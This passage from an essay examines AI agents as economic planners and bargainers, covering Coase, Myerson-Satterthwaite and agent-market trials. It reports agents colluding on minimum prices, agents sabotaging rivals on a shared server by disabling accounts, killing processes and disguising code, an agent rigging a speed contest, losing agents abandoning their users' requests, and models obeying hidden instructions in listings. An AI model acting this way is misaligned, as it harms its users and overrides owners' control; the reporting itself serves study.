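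The agents' wealth ranking also changed more in longer runs. After two weeks, it had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting ranking, which suggests an economy with almost no mobility. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks.

### Objections that more capable AI can answer

Even with realistic agents, finding an equilibrium can take too long. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding one is, in general, as hard as any problem in a class for which nobody knows a fast method. This is also a reason to doubt that real markets always reach equilibrium. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and a planner often needs only an approximate answer. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute. Faster computers and better algorithms can therefore reduce this difficulty, but they don't solve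 the problem of bank runs, where both equilibria are already easy to calculate.

Another objection is that publishing a forecast changes what it predicts. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. Suppose a forecast of x visitors to Arthur's bar leads 90 − x/2 people to come. A forecast of 80 brings only 50 people, but a forecast of 60 brings 60. An accurate forecast like this always exists if attendance changes smoothly with the forecast. Attendance can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0 or above 100 when the forecast is 100, so attendance and forecast must be equal at some point from 0 to 100.

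The argument fails if everyone reacts at the same threshold, as in Arthur's original problem and perhaps among copies of one model. In other cases, better AI can help forecasters estimate the reaction and find a forecast that allows for it.

In the bank example, though, forecasts of 25 and 100 withdrawals would both come true if everyone believed them. A forecaster who chooses between them is in effect recommending an outcome, so accuracy can't be the only standard for the choice.

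### Objections that remain

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data may disappear when policy changes, because people adjust their expectations and decisions. For example, data from decades of insured banking would show that bad news about a bank rarely makes ordinary depositors panic. A model that learned only this pattern would predict that the government could safely abolish deposit insurance, even though the insurance is the reason depositors rarely panic.

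Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist avoids this problem because its agents learn new behaviour whenever taxes change. The agents do learn new ways to pursue their goals, but the researchers chose those goals and the possible actions. In *Economic World Model*, households react to new circumstances, but always in the way the network learned from 2014 to 2018 data. More capable agents might work out for themselves that uninsured depositors should worry. But nobody can check how closely their reactions to an untried policy match real people's until someone tries the policy, at least on a small scale, as Koster and colleagues did.

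Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper may know that a supplier is about to close, and prices convey such knowledge without anyone reporting it. AI weakens this objection by making local information easier to gather and process. But people often don't know what they would do until they face the choice, and they may have good reasons to lie about what they do know.

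The bank can't see which depositors really need their money. If it paid only those who said they did, then in a panic everyone would say so. Similarly, if a planner taxed people according to the skill they reported, nobody would admit to being skilled. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the reason to lie, so the planner needs rules that make it in people's interest to tell the truth. Agents that bargain for people with private information need such rules too. The deposit contract gives depositors a reason to be honest in calm times, because those who can wait prefer the later payment of 1.81.

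Someone also has to decide what the model should aim for. When Mi and colleagues told their planner to maximise social welfare instead of GDP, it raised simulated welfare by 34% and lowered simulated GDP by 11%, compared with a language model working without the simulation. More computing power can make estimates of this trade-off more accurate, but it can't settle which result is better. A vote can settle that, as in Koster and colleagues' experiment, but when Karten and colleagues let three agents elect the tax planner, two of them kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

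## Agents that bargain for people as a cure for coordination failures

A planner who designs rules for everyone has to know a great deal about people. Bargaining requires less knowledge, because people can settle a dispute themselves if each knows what the outcome is worth to them. The hope that AI agents could bargain for people rests on an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960.

### The workshop and its neighbour

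Suppose a workshop earns an extra 300 a month by running a noisy machine in the evenings, and the noise does 500 a month of harm to the neighbour. Stopping the evening work would make the two of them better off by a total of 200 a month.

- If the neighbour has a legal right to quiet, the workshop would have to pay at least 500 for permission to run the machine. The machine earns only 300, so it stays off.
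- If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbour can offer it 400 a month for silence. Each of them gains 100, and the machine stays off.

If the noise did only 200 worth of harm, the machine would run in both cases. Coase argued that when bargaining is free and the rights are clear, the parties reach the efficient result whoever holds the right, and the right determines only who pays.

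Bargaining is seldom free, as Coase stressed. *Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. If these come to 250 a month, a deal that creates 200 in value isn't worth making, and a workshop with the right to make noise will stay noisy.

### The proposal to make bargaining nearly free

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of the difficulty people have in finding one another, stating their terms and committing to a deal. He thinks this difficulty is largely why governments rely on blunt bans. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

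In one of Krier's examples, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma and quotes a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents waive their charges. Taxis could also pay to cross a neighbourhood closed to through traffic, and a developer could pay residents to accept an ugly building. Krier would also let agents vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, with equal weight for each person.

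Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), start from the same idea but are more cautious. Today people do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance, and agents could do it at very low cost. An agent can also bargain with many parties at once and keep going for months.

But when sending an offer takes almost no effort, people send too many. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers already receive so many job applications written with AI that it is harder to find the right candidate. This is the same problem as the overloaded job queue, and charging a price can help here too. For example, the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI programs for each page they collect. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

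The proposal is most convincing for stag hunts. In the hunt that needed ten people, the hunters' agents could sign a contract that binds each hunter only if all ten sign. Nobody risks anything by signing, so the doubt that kept the hunters chasing hares disappears. Other disputes are harder to settle, even if negotiation takes no time, effort or money.

### Values that each side has a reason to hide

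Coase's argument assumes that the workshop and the neighbour each know what silence is worth to the other, but usually each knows only what it is worth to themselves. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this lack of information can be enough to prevent efficient deals.

Suppose the workshop has the right to make noise. Silence would cost it either 100 or 500 a month and would be worth either 200 or 600 a month to the neighbour. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows their total gain from a deal in each case.

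| | Quiet is worth 200 | Quiet is worth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| **Silence costs 100** | 100 | 500 |
| **Silence costs 500** | no worthwhile deal | 100 |

The average gain is (100 + 500 + 100) / 4 = 175. A hypothetical bargaining procedure would produce a deal in all three worthwhile cases, never make anyone expect a loss from taking part, and give both sides a reason to be honest.

1. A workshop with a cost of 500 gets a deal half the time, and must receive at least 500 on average when it does.
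2. A workshop with a cost of 100 could claim that its cost was 500. It would then gain at least 400 half the time, or 200 on average, so it will be honest only if honesty also earns it at least 200.
3. A neighbour who values quiet at 600 could claim to value it at 200. This neighbour would get quiet half the time for 200 or less, so honesty must again be worth at least 200.
4. Each side is the type with a reason to lie half the time. The procedure must therefore pay out at least 100 + 100 = 200 on average, but the deals create only 175.

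Unless someone else adds 25 to every negotiation, some worthwhile deals will fail. For example, a neighbour who values quiet at 600 and can make only a single final offer does best to offer 100. The workshop accepts that offer half the time, so the neighbour gains 250 on average, whereas an offer of 500 would always be accepted but gain the neighbour only 100. If the workshop's cost is 500, it rejects the low offer, and the two sides lose a deal worth 100.

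Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers costs and values that can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. If both are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure makes a deal only when the gain is at least 25. It still captures about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses would have produced small gains. Faster negotiation can't recover the rest, and a more capable agent may just be better at hiding its user's limit. The loss shrinks when many buyers and sellers trade interchangeable goods, since none of them has much influence on the price. Agents can help by bringing more traders together, but that doesn't help a workshop that has to bargain with its existing neighbours.

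Krier replies that the right rules can make honesty the best strategy. Homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. Software would then combine these figures into one final offer, with the same price for every owner. In his view, owners who overstated their minimum would only risk losing the deal.

The example doesn't quite work if every owner must agree, because each owner is then paid the highest figure any of them names. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If all three report these figures honestly, each gets $30,000. If the third claims $45,000 instead, each gets $45,000 and the developer still accepts. The owners don't know the developer's limit, so they have to weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the deal, as the neighbour did.

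Krier's second safeguard is a regular tax on the price an owner claims. At a rate of 5%, adding $10,000 to the claim costs $500 a year. That cancels the expected benefit of the higher claim only if the chance of a sale is also 5% a year, so someone has to set the rate to match that chance. The tax also charges people for being attached to their homes. An owner who wouldn't sell for less than $1 million would owe $50,000 a year, even if similar houses sold for $400,000.

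### When hundreds must pay

Larger groups also face *free-riding*, which means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. Suppose a factory has the right to emit smoke, and a filter would cost $100,000. Cleaner air would be worth $500 to each of 500 residents, or $250,000 in total. Their agents draft a contract under which the factory installs the filter if at least 400 residents pay $250 each, and everyone gets a refund if too few sign.

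One resident's signature matters only if exactly 399 of the others sign. If each of the others signs with a probability of 80%, this has about a 4.5% chance of happening, so signing brings an expected benefit of about $22. Signing costs about $130 on average, because the contract succeeds slightly more than half the time. An agent that serves its own user will refuse to sign, and if all the agents reason this way, there is no filter. The refund removes the fear of paying for nothing, which is enough in a stag hunt, but each resident is still tempted to let others pay.

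The contract could instead require all 500 signatures, at $200 each. Every signature would then be decisive, so a resident who gains $500 would have a reason to sign. But a single resident who doesn't mind the smoke, or who pretends not to, could block the filter or demand a payment for signing. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if the cost grows with the group and some members may value the project at less than their share, the chance of a voluntary agreement falls towards zero as the group gets larger, even when the project is worth more than it costs.

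Krier expects agents to overcome this by forming coalitions instantly. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents naming a single price for accepting more pollution from a factory. In that example, the factory has to pay the residents, so no resident has to contribute. But each resident gains by demanding a larger share, and their demands may add up to more than the factory will pay.

He also suggests that a coalition that blocks a project should compensate the people who would have benefited from it. This would discourage unreasonable refusals, but someone would have to impose the rule on owners who never agreed to it. Binding majority votes, which town councils already use, would deal with both free-riders and hold-outs. Agents could make such votes easier to hold and better informed, though the result would no longer be a voluntary bargain.

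### Keeping promises and dividing rights

A workshop that has accepted money to stay quiet can still switch its machine on. Krier proposes *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment until the other side has kept its promise, as well as reputation systems for agents and, as a last resort, courts. Escrow works well when a sensor can check the result, such as whether a truck entered a street, but is less useful when the parties disagree about whether someone did a job properly.

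Some deals, such as agreements to fix prices, should fail. Anthropic gave agents in its pricing game a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Courts wouldn't enforce such a deal, and agents in the vending-machine contest broke theirs, but when bargaining takes less effort, it is easier to try again.

Governments pose a different problem, which Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A government can't make a fully binding promise not to misuse its power later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier answers that public records of deals and automated audits would make broken promises more visible and more damaging to the government. These measures might deter a government that faces elections, but would do less to restrain one that doesn't.

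Coase's result also depends on both sides being able to pay. Suppose the neighbour has only 150 a month to spare. With a right to quiet, the neighbour would still refuse any offer below 500, which is more than the 300 the machine earns, so the machine would stay off. Without that right, the neighbour couldn't match the 300, so the machine would run. The starting right therefore determines whether the machine runs, as well as who pays. Krier accepts this, and adds that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He would begin with existing legal rights, leave changes to those rights to democratic politics, and have the state provide basic agents or computing credits to people who can't afford them.

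Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving each user an equal budget of a special currency for bidding on shared resources, such as computing power. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody preferred someone else's share to their own. They acknowledge that equal budgets won't produce equal results if some agents bid better than others.

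### Trial markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a better agent is worth. In December 2025, Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone, each with $100 to spend. In the market whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

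Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price across all deals was about $20. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

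The people whose agent was Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people whose agent was Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance.

A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without wasting any, so these losses don't contradict Coase. But they weaken one of Krier's replies, that users will quickly identify and abandon agents that serve them badly, because people could see the deals they got but not the ones a better agent would have made. The volunteers in the experiment all came from one company and traded inexpensive goods, and nobody had to settle a dispute.

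The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents understand the people they represent. After a five-minute chat about reading habits, an agent agreed with its user about which of two books was better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their users. Myerson and Satterthwaite, by contrast, assumed that each side knew its own value. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do better where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house, for example, mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

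In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market with invented customers and businesses. Up to 100 customer agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. They could search, send messages and pay, while the businesses' agents answered questions and proposed orders. A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements.

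Customer agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

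The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. This doesn't hurt customers if the offers are equally good. But if customers' agents rarely wait for a second offer, a business gains more by answering quickly than by charging less. The agents ran on 2025 models, and newer ones may compare more offers. A marketplace could remove the advantage of answering first by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them all at once.

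GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often paid businesses that hid instructions to AI agents in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever did. A person whose agent is tricked this way may lose more than the few dollars that separated Opus from Haiku.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic has also tested agents in an actual dispute. It gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

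All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents typically removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide.

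The truces came partly from better judgement, but greater capability also made the agents more dangerous opponents. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out and then negotiated. Coase's argument requires clear rights, and here no agent had a better claim to the server than the others. If the owner had said whose instructions took priority, the agents would have had much less to fight over.

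Some Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent using Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' requests. In Coase's example, the losing side receives a payment that leaves it better off, but these users got nothing, and nobody had asked them whether they would accept the contest.

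### Identity, reputation and courts for agents

People can rely on a deal partly because they know whom to blame if it fails. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that it may be hard even to identify which AI caused a harm, since agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and one "agent" may already combine several models.

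Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent a permanent digital identity, with a cryptographic key for signing its deals. For some purposes, the user would also have to prove that they are a unique human being, for example with an iris scan. This proof would stop one person from claiming 50 shares of a resource by starting 50 agents, the same loophole that weakened quotas. People could still sell or lend their proof.

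Companies also disagree about who should control an agent's access. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, for example, are disputing whether shopping agents must identify themselves. A compromise proposed in Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, would let the user decide whom the agent acts for and the platform decide where it may act. The platform would still be able to shut out agents that compare its prices with a rival's.

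A lasting identity lets an agent build a reputation. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, a marketplace signs a record of each completed deal, and the next buyer checks the signature. Suppose a good record is worth $50 in future business and cheating on a deal would gain $30. The agent earns more by being honest, unless it can start again under a new name and get just as much business. The record is also less informative if the owner has since switched to a different model, because it describes the old model's behaviour.

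Tomašev and colleagues propose handling disputes at three levels. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, automated judges could freeze a payment while they gathered evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would show what each agent had done. This system could make small claims affordable, such as those over a clean-air fee that is smaller than a lawyer's bill. But overseers that run on the same model as the traders may overlook the same problems as the traders, and a dishonest trader could file complaints just to freeze a rival's money. The records also can't show who should pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of cooperating agents as a single legal entity, like a company, but victims would get compensation only if that entity had money or insurance.

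Tomašev and colleagues' most ambitious idea is to keep agent markets partly separate from the rest of the economy, perhaps with their own currency. Limits on exchanging that currency could keep a crash in the agent markets from spreading. However, a completely sealed market would be useless for settling real disputes, since the neighbour wants actual quiet and the workshop wants money it can spend outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single company or government controls how separate these markets are. A firm that keeps its agents inside the barrier may lose business to one that doesn't, so building the barrier is itself a coordination problem. They recommend starting with supervised trials, such as sharing out water in one farming district, where an authority can set the starting rights and require everyone to take part. This avoids several of the obstacles to voluntary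 deals.

In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, doubts that good individual deals are enough. He argues that a user who authorises an agent is bound by what it agrees, but nobody authorises the standard prices and terms that emerge from thousands of such deals, and people without agents may still have to accept them. He cites an experiment by Laurito and co-authors in which language models choosing between products or papers tended to favour descriptions written by other language models, so people who write their own offers may also be at a disadvantage.

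Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. An agent that cheated another platform's agent might then keep a clean record on its own platform. He prefers several institutions with different powers, and judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Reputation records and automated judges don't meet that standard if they handle only disputes between the two sides of a deal. For example, if residents of other streets pay trucks to stay away, a person whose street fills with those trucks has no contract to complain about.
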